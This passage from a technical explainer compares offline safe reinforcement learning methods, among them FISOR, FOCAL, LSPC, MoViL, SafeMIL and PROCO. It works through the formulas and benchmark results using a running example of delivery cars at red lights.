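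$V_h^\pi(s)$ is the worst violation that policy $\pi$ will reach from state $s$, and $V_h^*(s)$ is the lowest such value that any policy could achieve. A state is feasible if $V_h^*(s)\le0$, and the feasible set contains all such states.

A car approaching a red light at 60 km/h on a dry road can stop in about 20 meters with full braking. Let $h$ be the car's position in meters past the stop line, so $h$ is negative before the line. From 30 meters away, the car can stop 10 meters short, so $V_h^*$ is about $-10$ and the state is feasible. From 10 meters away, it ends up 10 meters past the line even with full braking, so $V_h^*$ is about 10 and the state is infeasible, although $h$ is still $-10$.

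Some actions can be unsafe even in a feasible state. $Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the worst future violation if the car takes action $a$ first and then drives as safely as possible. If the car 30 meters away holds its speed for one second, it covers about 17 meters and can no longer stop before the line. $Q_h^*$ for that action is about 6.5.

Because these values can be well below zero, small errors usually don't change their sign. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this helps by replacing $V_h$ with an ordinary cost value on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. Average normalized reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and the policy exceeded the cost limit on two tasks.

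### How FISOR learns from the log

Nobody can try out every policy offline, so FISOR estimates the values with a modified Bellman update:

$$Q_h(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\big\}$$

The maximum carries a future violation back to the actions that lead to it. In principle, $V_h(s')$ is the lowest $Q_h$ among all actions at the next state. But searching all actions would bring back extrapolation error, because the search would tend to pick actions whose danger the network underestimates.

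FISOR therefore fits $V_h$ only to the $Q_h$ values of logged actions, using a squared error weighted by $\omega=0.9$ when $V_h$ is above $Q_h$ and by 0.1 when it is below. This pulls $V_h$ toward the values of the least dangerous logged actions. FISOR estimates reward values separately with IQL, which reverses the weighting to approximate the value of the best logged action.

Finally, the policy imitates the log with a weight on each action:

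$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp\big(\alpha_1A_r(s,a)\big)&\text{if }V_h(s)\le0\text{ and }Q_h(s,a)\le0\\[2pt]0&\text{if }V_h(s)\le0\text{ and }Q_h(s,a)>0\\[2pt]\exp\big(-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)\big)&\text{if }V_h(s)>0\end{cases}$$

Here $A_r=Q_r-V_r$ measures how much more reward an action earns than the state's value, and $A_h=Q_h-V_h$ is the same difference for danger. The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ control how far the policy may depart from the log. The policy is trained to seek reward among the safe actions in feasible states, and to minimize the coming violation, regardless of reward, in infeasible ones.

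A diffusion model learns from the weighted actions. At each step it proposes 16 actions, and the program takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. The method doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier to counter the tendency to imitate the log. In a feasible state, a dangerous action has zero weight, no matter how many couriers took it.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the rule for infeasible states, costs rose on all six tasks they tested and exceeded the limit on five. On CarGoal2, normalized cost rose from 0.33 to 5.46. Without the rule, the policy learns only from feasible states, so it does not learn how to recover after leaving them.

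### How many couriers have to stop?

The asymmetric loss only approximates the minimum, and the approximation can be poor when few logged actions are safe. Keswani and colleagues, following Zheng and colleagues, set $h$ to $-1$ for a state without cost and 25 for a state with one. With $\gamma=0.99$, stopping at the delivery firm's red light has a $Q_h$ of $-1$, and driving on has a $Q_h$ of 24.74. Since 800 of 1,000 couriers drove on, the best-fitting $V_h$ solves

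$$0.8\times0.1\,(24.74-V_h)=0.2\times0.9\,(V_h+1)$$

which gives about 6.9. The junction counts as infeasible, although 200 couriers stopped there safely. For $V_h$ to fall below zero, about 73 percent of the couriers would have to stop. A network that fits many states at once would not return exactly these numbers, but the loss pushes it in this direction.

With $\omega=0.99$, the required share falls to about 20 percent, but the estimate then depends more on the few actions with the lowest predicted danger, including any whose danger the network underestimates. Replacing the 25 with a smaller number also lowers the share, and with 1, about 10 percent would be enough. But discounting weakens the warning at each step back from a violation, so an unavoidable violation 69 or more steps away would count as harmless. With 25, this happens only at 325 steps.

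This kind of mistake mainly lowers FISOR's reward. FISOR treats the red light as infeasible and picks the least dangerous logged action, which is stopping. The approach to the junction inherits the positive value, so reward doesn't affect the car's actions there either.

### FOCAL drops some actions from training

Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, learns feasibility as FISOR does but trains the policy differently. FISOR's exponential weights magnify errors, so an estimate of $A_r$ that is 2 too high multiplies an action's weight by 7.4 when $\alpha_1=1$. FOCAL instead adjusts the policy in the direction that improves the estimated value, as TD3+BC does. Its actor is a conditional variational autoencoder, which turns a random code into an action in a single step.

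For a logged action $a$ and the actor's reconstruction $\hat a$, training minimizes one of two losses:

$$\text{feasible: }\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_rQ_r(s,\hat a)\qquad\quad\text{infeasible: }\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_hQ_h(s,\hat a)$$

where $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ balance these terms. A mask selects the examples. The feasible loss applies only when $V_h(s)$ and $Q_h(s,a)$ are both zero or negative, and the infeasible loss only when both are positive. FOCAL leaves every other example out of the policy update.

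If 800 of the 1,000 couriers had stopped, $V_h$ would be about $-0.3$, and the junction would count as feasible. FOCAL would train its policy on the 800 stops and drop the 200 crossings. Staying close to the log would then mean acting like the couriers who stopped, which is what a conservative learner needs.

With the firm's actual log, the mask has the opposite effect. $V_h$ is 6.9, so the state counts as infeasible, even though the 200 stops are safe actions. FOCAL treats a safe action in an infeasible state as a contradiction, so it drops the stops and leaves only the 800 crossings. The loss still pushes the policy away from danger, but Keswani and colleagues prove that it can move the training target only a limited distance from the logged action, which may not be enough to turn a crossing into a stop.

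Keswani and colleagues attribute such contradictions to approximation error in the networks, but the calculation shows that the loss can produce them even when the fit is exact. On AntVelocity, fewer than 5 percent of examples were contradictory, and keeping them made little difference. Nobody has tested the mask on a log where safe actions are in the minority.

At deployment, FOCAL generates 16 actions and takes the one with the highest estimated reward among those with $Q_h\le0$. If none qualifies, it takes the least dangerous. It also draws less varied codes when $V_h$ is near or above zero, which keeps the actions more typical in risky states. On CarGoal1, this adjustment kept the cost within the limit, while each of three fixed settings exceeded it.

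### What FISOR and FOCAL achieve

Each method kept its average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks in its paper's main results. Both papers used the stricter limits of 10 and 5. The table compares the methods using results from Keswani and colleagues, with normalized cost followed by normalized reward in parentheses.

| Task or suite | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 (−0.02) | 0.72 (−0.01) |
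| CarGoal1 | 0.83 (0.49) | 0.80 (0.61) |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 (0.06) | 0.65 (0.21) |
| SafetyGymnasium, nine tasks | 0.39 (0.33) | 0.39 (0.47) |
| BulletSafetyGym, eight tasks | 0.10 (0.39) | 0.17 (0.54) |
| MetaDrive, nine tasks | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.70 (0.35) |

FOCAL earned clearly more reward than FISOR in the two robot suites. In driving, it earned about the same reward, but its cost was almost three times as high. FOCAL is faster, taking 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

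On CarButton1, both policies are safe but earn less reward than any recorded trajectory. Imitation also earned almost nothing there and had many more safety violations, so avoiding them was an improvement, but the robot still did not do its task. FISOR also scored −0.04 on SwimmerVelocity and 0.01 on CarButton2. Because the benchmark ranks safety first, a robot that barely moves can rank above one that completes the task but slightly exceeds the safety limit.

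These results do not show that either method meets a hard constraint, because the benchmark measures average cost. FOCAL's cost of 0.80 on CarGoal1 means an average of eight units per episode, where a hard constraint would allow none. The average can also hide a bad training run. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs, which is possible only if one run had nearly twice the permitted cost and the other two had almost none.

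Keswani and colleagues say that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states. They checked its danger estimates on five tasks against what happened later in each episode. On the three tasks where violations occurred, between 12.5 and 25.7 percent of the steps that preceded or included a violation had counted as feasible. Some of these estimates may have been right at the time if the policy made its mistake later. On all five tasks, between 9 and 32 percent of the steps with no later violation had counted as infeasible.

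### LSPC limits the policy's choice of codes

In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) consider FISOR excessively conservative. Their method, LSPC, goes back to expected total cost but builds the safety constraint into the model that generates the policy's actions. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder to imitate logged actions, weighting each by $\exp(m(V_c-Q_c))$, where $V_c$ and $Q_c$ are the expected future costs of the state and the action, and $m$ sets how strongly cost affects the weight.

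Codes near zero produce the actions most typical of this weighted log. One version, LSPC-S, draws codes only from that region. Another, LSPC-O, trains a second network to find the highest-reward codes in that region.

How safe the region is depends on which actions carry the most weight in the log. At the firm's junction, with $m=1$, each stop counts 2.7 times as much as a crossing, but stops are so much rarer that they make up only 40 percent of the total weight. Driving on is then the most typical action, and restricting the codes would probably favor it. With $m=3$, stops make up 83 percent, and the restriction works as intended.

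In Koirala and colleagues' tests, LSPC-O stayed within the limit on all 28 tasks. On the driving tasks, it earned a reward of 0.72, twice FISOR's 0.36, with a cost of 0.29. Those scores are averages over the benchmark's three limits. When Keswani and colleagues tested LSPC under their stricter limits, it failed on 11 of 26 tasks.

The choice of limits explains part of the difference. On the easy road with sparse traffic, LSPC-O's score of 0.46 corresponds to a cost return of about 7.9, which would score 1.58 at a limit of 5. Keswani and colleagues measured 1.57. But on CarButton1, the original score corresponds to a cost return of about 4 at the benchmark's usual limits, and Keswani and colleagues' score corresponds to about 34. A different limit can't explain that gap, because LSPC does not use the limit in training.

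### Monotone Viability Learning

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem of fading warnings by asking a yes-or-no question for longer and longer horizons. Let $\mathcal K_0$ be the set of states that do not break the rule. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action is certain to lead back into the current set:

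$$\mathcal K_{k+1}=\big\{s\in\mathcal K_k:\ \text{some action leads from }s\text{ into }\mathcal K_k\text{ with probability 1}\big\}$$

A state in $\mathcal K_k$ therefore allows at least $k$ more steps without a violation. Suppose each step lasts half a second. The car that is 10 meters from the red light at 60 km/h can brake for one step and still be short of the line, but it crosses the line during the second, so its current state is in $\mathcal K_1$ but not in $\mathcal K_2$. Under mild conditions, the sets shrink toward the true feasible set as $k$ grows.

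To learn these sets from a log, their method, MoViL, trains a classifier for each horizon. A logged step counts as a success if it involves no violation and ends in the set for the previous horizon. MoViL keeps a state if the classifier estimates that at least 10 percent of the logged actions there succeed. It also keeps any state that was followed by $k$ violation-free steps in the log, whatever the classifier predicts. At the firm's junction, 20 percent of couriers stopped, so MoViL with an accurate classifier would keep the state that FISOR's estimate rejects.

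Wang and Zhang prove that, if transitions are deterministic, this can recover the feasible states where the logged behavior stays safe with at least some probability $\alpha$. The threshold must be higher than the largest overestimate of the success rate and no higher than $\alpha$ minus the largest underestimate. If 20 percent of couriers stop and the estimates are within 5 points of the truth, any threshold above 5 and up to 15 percent works. If only 1 percent stop, no threshold works. So "feasible" here means feasible using actions that were reasonably common in the log.

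One test compared the sets of states that FISOR and MoViL learned to classify as safe with a precise numerical solution. The test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a round obstacle. FISOR wrongly rejected 5.5 percent of the safe states but accepted no unsafe ones. MoViL rejected only 0.6 percent of the safe states but accepted 0.4 percent of the unsafe ones. The log contained 200,000 steps with randomly chosen steering, so it covered the possible actions far better than a log of couriers with similar habits would.

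MoViL's driving policy is a simple imitator, trained on the 20% of low-cost trajectories with the highest reward. At each step, another network estimates whether the imitator's action leads to a state in the learned set. If the estimate is below 0.99, the program compares ten similar actions, including the original, and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The table gives Wang and Zhang's results at a cost limit of 10 for every task, again with normalized reward in parentheses.

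| Suite | FISOR | LSPC | MoViL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.17 (0.43) | 0.88 (0.50) | 0.04 (0.56) |
| MetaDrive | 0.38 (0.40) | 1.09 (0.71) | 0.03 (0.58) |
| Tasks within the limit | 16 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 17 of 17 |

MoViL combined low cost with good reward, so safety on these tasks did not require a policy that barely moves. The filtered data contributed to this result. On BulletSafetyGym, the imitator alone had a cost close to the limit and slightly more reward than the full method. Adding the check on each action lowered the cost much further.

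FISOR's one failure here, on the easy road with dense traffic, also shows how much results vary between laboratories. Its score of 1.26 means a cost return of about 13 per trip, ten times what Zheng and colleagues reported for the same task.

### When the log contains few safe actions

All these methods estimate safety from the same log that contains the unsafe behavior. If no courier in the log turned into the side street before the junction, the estimate of $V_h$ doesn't account for that escape, and a state where it is the only safe option counts as infeasible. The policy is then trained to choose the least harmful of the logged actions, all of which may break the rule.

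This problem is more visible on tempting logs. Yao and colleagues tested FISOR on such logs, and on DroneRun its normalized cost was 2.52 at a limit of 20, or about 50 per episode. That was better than imitation and BCQ-Lag, but well over the limit. On the benchmark's standard log for the same task, FISOR's cost was about 3 per episode in Zheng and colleagues' tests and about 6 in Wang and Zhang's. These figures are directly comparable because FISOR does not adapt to a cost limit. They come from different teams, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the log caused much of it.

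Keswani and colleagues tried a change in the other direction, training FOCAL on only the 20 percent of trajectories with the lowest cost. The policy had no violations on three velocity tasks, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 for the hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 for the ant. The reward for the half-cheetah barely fell.

### Rare accidents and the hard constraint

A hard constraint is also difficult to apply when outcomes depend on chance. If another driver might swerve into the car at any moment, no action is safe with probability 1, and the strict feasible set may exclude every state in which the car is moving.

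The learned estimates are more lenient. FISOR and FOCAL fit $Q_h$ by squared error, which averages over the outcomes in the log. If an action leads to a violation with probability $q$ and is otherwise harmless, its estimate is

$$Q_h=-1+25.74\,q$$

This stays below zero until $q$ reaches about 3.9 percent. If the firm assigns a cost only to collisions, which ended 5 of the 800 crossings, crossing has a $Q_h$ of about $-0.84$ and counts as safe. MoViL would also accept crossing, because the estimated success rate of 99.4 percent is above the threshold of 99 percent.

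Replacing the 25 with 200 would make $Q_h$ positive for these crossings. But if the firm again counted every crossing on red as a violation, about 96 percent of couriers would have to stop at a junction before FISOR estimated that it was feasible.

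## What if the harm is unlabeled, mislabeled or never recorded?

Cost limits and feasibility estimates both require correct labels for the harm in the log. The delivery firm may have no such labels, because reckless driving is hard to define at the level of a single step. It may instead have 50 trips that drew complaints and thousands that nobody has reviewed.

### Learning from a few bad trips

Jang and colleagues designed SafeDICE for this situation in 2023. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) compares it with a new method and calls the marked trips "non-preferred", meaning that the trips earn high reward but violate the safety limit. Neither method uses rewards, so both can only imitate the better part of the unlabeled log.

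SafeDICE trains a classifier to distinguish steps in the bad trips from steps in the unlabeled log. Let $c$ be the classifier's probability that a step comes from the bad trips, and $\alpha$ the share of bad behavior in the unlabeled log. Subtracting that share shows how common each step is in the good trips, relative to the whole log:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{1-(1+\alpha)\,c(s,a)}{(1-\alpha)\,\big(1-c(s,a)\big)}$$

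Suppose the car runs the red light on every bad trip and on 80 percent of the unlabeled ones. With $\alpha=0.8$, running the light gets a weight of 0 and stopping gets a weight of 5, so a policy that imitates the weighted log always stops. If the firm assumes that $\alpha$ is 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and 2, and the car runs 60 percent of red lights. On longer trips, another network adjusts the weights to account for where each step leads.

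SafeMIL learns a cost for each step. "MIL" stands for multiple instance learning, in which a label applies to a bag of examples instead of to each one. SafeMIL fills one bag with $K$ short pieces of bad trips and another with $K$ pieces of unlabeled trips. A network $\hat c$ gives every step a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average cost of its pieces:

$$\text{Score}(B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)$$

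Training adjusts $\hat c$ so that the bad bag scores higher than the unlabeled one. Suppose bad trips contain four red-light crossings each and unlabeled trips one on average, while both contain ten left turns. Ignoring discounting, raising the cost of a crossing by 0.1 widens the gap between the scores by 0.3, and raising the cost of a left turn leaves it unchanged. Training therefore assigns a higher cost to whatever is more common in the bad trips, which may include harmless behavior. If most complaints came from one busy district, for example, driving there would be assigned a higher cost too.

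Comparing bags of trips instead of single trips reduces the noise from bad trips in the unlabeled log. If only 20 percent of unlabeled trips are good, four in five are bad, so comparing one with a trip marked bad gives little information. Burnwal and colleagues show that a bag of $K$ unlabeled trips contains at least one good trip with probability $1-(1-g)^K$, where $g$ is the share of good trips. With $g=0.2$ and $K=16$, this is 97 percent. If all bad trips are about equally unsafe, a bag of only bad trips should then score higher than the unlabeled bag.

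Finally, the policy imitates the unlabeled trips, weighting each by $\exp(-\hat C/\beta)$, where $\hat C$ is the trip's learned cost and $\beta$ is 0.5. If crossing adds 1 to the learned cost, the firm's 800 crossings count as 108, but the car still runs 35 percent of lights. If crossing adds 3, the car runs about 1 percent. The learned cost has no natural unit, so the firm cannot use it to enforce a limit such as one crossing in ten arrivals.

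Burnwal and colleagues tested both methods on six DSRL tasks, with 50 bad and 200 unlabeled trajectories per task. The table shows each policy's cost return minus the cost return of a reference policy trained using COptiDICE with the true rewards and costs. T-REX-WBC compares single trajectories instead of bags.

| Task | Imitation | T-REX-WBC | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2dVelocity | 14.7 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
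| SwimmerVelocity | 89.8 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 |
| AntVelocity | 38.5 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| PointButton1 | −10.7 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four tasks, and its reward was at least 0.87 on every task, on a scale where the reference scores 1. SafeDICE had a higher average cost than plain imitation on three tasks, though a competitor ran those tests.

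COptiDICE, the reference policy, exceeded the limit on most benchmark tasks, so a difference of zero does not mean that a policy is safe. On PointButton1, every method had a lower average cost than the reference, but the worst fifth of SafeMIL's episodes had a cost 97 above the reference's average. The paper's headline figure, a median performance 3.7 times better than the best baseline, is also hard to interpret, because it summarizes ratios that range from 0.12 to 29.88 and would all change with a different reference policy.

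The test data also made the problem easier. The trajectories came only from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of each log, so on Walker2dVelocity the good ones had an average cost of 12 and the bad ones 325. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) criticizes SafeDICE for assuming such a division, since real trajectories vary in how unsafe they are. Its newer method also learns costs by comparing trajectories, but it then trains a cost critic on those costs and penalizes the imitator for high-cost actions. On logs with varied costs, the paper reports a cost nearly 2.8 times lower than the best earlier method's.

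### Violations recorded as safe

The costs recorded in a log can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues simulated this by selecting 1, 5 or 10 percent of the high-cost trajectories, lowering their recorded cost below the limit and raising their recorded reward, so that unsafe behavior was labeled as safe and high-reward.

They report that several algorithms degraded drastically, losing much of their reward while their cost rose. They name only CPQ, on the SafetyGymnasium tasks. They plot the size of the effect but give no numerical values.

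The red-light example suggests that mislabeled costs should affect safety filters and CDT more than a cost critic. Suppose 80 of the 800 crossings are recorded with a cost of 0 and a reward of 20. A filter that keeps only safe trips keeps those 80 along with the 200 stops, so a policy that imitates the filtered data runs 29 percent of red lights. CDT, conditioned on a return of 20 and a cost of 0, would always cross because only the mislabeled crossings match. A cost critic averages over all the crossings, so its estimate falls only from 1 to 0.9, still far above a limit of 0.1.

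CPQ uses a cost critic, so by this reasoning it should have coped well. It did not, probably because the benchmark tasks rarely return to exactly the same state. A mislabeled trajectory may then be the only example in its region, so the critic has no correct labels to average with the wrong one, and the policy learns to pursue the inflated reward.

Mistakes in real logs may also be less scattered than in this test. If the firm's cameras misread the color of traffic lights at night, every night-time crossing has a cost of 0. Averaging does not correct that error, and the car learns to run red lights after dark.

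### Violations that the log never shows

Now suppose the firm records a new log in which a supervisor takes over before any violation occurs. The log may still include a car traveling at 60 km/h ten meters from a red light, too close to stop in time. FISOR can't identify this state as infeasible because no recorded violation follows it. Since the log contains no violations at all, FISOR treats every state as feasible and maximizes reward.

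*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROCO, a four-step method that uses a written safety rule to fill this gap.

1. A language model turns the rule into a short program that classifies states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions tell it to count near misses as unsafe too.
2. PROCO tests the program on up to 100 known unsafe transitions, if the firm has any, and on the safe log. The program should catch all the unsafe transitions and flag between 10 and 30 percent of the safe data. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries again, up to ten times.
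3. Seven networks learn from the log to predict the next state, and PROCO keeps the best five. Starting from logged states, the current policy takes one imagined step with some random noise. PROCO keeps the step as an example of a violation if any of the five predictions breaks the rule.
4. An existing method such as FISOR learns its danger estimates from the log and the imagined violations. It learns its reward estimates and its policy from the log alone.

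In one task, the written rule forbids a robot from coming within 0.3 meters of a hazard. The first program flagged only 2 percent of the safe data. The second widened the distance to 0.6 meters and flagged 40 percent. The final version used 0.45 meters. Each revision also changed the permitted distance from pillars.

The extra margin matters because PROCO predicts only one step ahead. After half a second of full braking, the car that was ten meters from the light is still traveling at 48 km/h, about 2.5 meters short of the line. A rule against only crossing on red would miss this danger, but a wider rule against being within five meters of a red light at more than 20 km/h would catch it.

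Xue and colleagues support this choice with a lower bound on the estimated danger of an infeasible state. If a violation is certain after $t$ steps, the bound is

$$\bar Q_h\;\ge\;(1-\gamma^t)\,h_{\min}+\gamma^t\,\big(h_{\max}-tK\delta\big)$$

where $\delta$ limits the model's error per step and $K$ measures how strongly such errors can affect the expected violation. With FISOR's values of $-1$ and 25 for safe and unsafe states, $\gamma=0.99$, $K=26$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 22 for a violation one step away. At ten steps it falls to about $-1$, the value of a perfectly safe state, so it guarantees nothing.

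### What the written rule achieved

Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the logs of 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks and set aside 100 unsafe transitions per task to test the programs. They then trained three methods with and without PROCO. One of these, CAPS, proposes several actions at each step and picks one that meets the cost limit. The table gives average cost divided by 10, with normalized reward in parentheses.

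| Method | Without PROCO | With PROCO | Tasks with a cost of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 (0.38) | 1.44 (0.19) | 2, then 8 |
| CAPS | 4.96 (0.38) | 0.69 (0.11) | 1, then 12 |
| FISOR | 10.70 (0.50) | 0.60 (0.14) | 0, then 15 |

Without PROCO, none of the three learned safe behavior from violation-free data, and FISOR's cost was more than twice that of plain imitation (4.44). The logs still contained the behavior leading up to the deleted violations, which is the situation the survival-instinct guarantee excludes.

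PROCO greatly reduced the violations, but the policies also accomplished much less of their tasks. FISOR's reward with PROCO was 0.02 or less on five of the 17 tasks, so part of its safety came from doing very little. PROCO's imagined violations also lowered the average cost of the cost-limit methods, from 17.58 to 4.33 for CPQ and from 8.66 to 3.08 for BCQ-Lag, but not enough to make them safe.

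In some of Xue and colleagues' own results, policies became less safe when PROCO was added, which contradicts their claim that this cannot happen, however inaccurate the model is. On Walker2dVelocity, cost rose from 0 to 2.08 for LSPC and from 0.39 to 2.83 for CAPS. Their proof covers the danger estimates, not the behavior of the trained policy.

Most of the improvement came from the rule. When the researchers used it only to relabel the log, with no imagined steps, FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to 1.27. Adding the imagined steps reduced it to 0.60. The cost was 1.51 without the instruction to count near misses and 1.45 without testing the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as o4-mini, the default language model, but DeepSeek R1 gave an average cost of 0.97.

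The tests in step 2 use real violations, so the main results do not show how PROCO performs when the firm has no record of harm. The figure of 1.45 comes from dropping the tests on both safe and unsafe data. Xue and colleagues did not report a result for dropping only the tests on unsafe data.

Errors in the model limit how far ahead PROCO can predict. The average cost rose from 0.87 with two imagined steps to 4.41 with five. The damage was confined to the navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict. On the five velocity tasks, the cost stayed within the limit even with five steps.

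The model's task also depends on the rule. For a rule about the stop line, the model must predict the car's own position, which it can learn from careful driving. For a rule against collisions, it must predict how other drivers respond when the car crosses on red, and a log without violations contains no examples of that. Xue and colleagues add that the program can use only what the state records.

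In another test, Xue and colleagues restored some of the deleted violations to the logs. With a tenth of them restored, FISOR's average cost was still about 7, compared with 0.75 for PROCO. PROCO's cost rose moderately as more were restored. The researchers suspect that the policy began to imitate the unsafe actions.

### What people have to supply

| Approach | Information from people | Harm it can miss |
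|---|---|---|
| Cost limits, FISOR | A correct cost for each step | Violations recorded as safe |
| SafeDICE, SafeMIL | A few dozen bad trips | Harm that is just as common in the unlabeled trips |
| PROCO | A written rule, a description of the state and ideally some unsafe steps | Harm that the rule omits or the state does not show |

For red lights, the firm would do best to write a rule, which takes one sentence and works even if every courier breaks it. SafeMIL would fail in that case because, when the unlabeled trips contain as many crossings as the bad ones, a higher penalty for crossing does not widen the gap between the bags, so training would not raise it. Marked trips are more useful for harms that people recognize but cannot define, such as intimidating other drivers. The firm could also use its 50 complaints to test a rule, much as PROCO uses its unsafe transitions.

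Measures of unfamiliarity, such as a count penalty or disagreement between models, cannot replace this information. Two cities could have logs with identical states, actions and outcomes, each with 800 right turns on red and 200 waits, even though one city allows the turn and the other bans it because it endangers pedestrians. Any measure calculated from these logs must treat the turn the same way in both cities.
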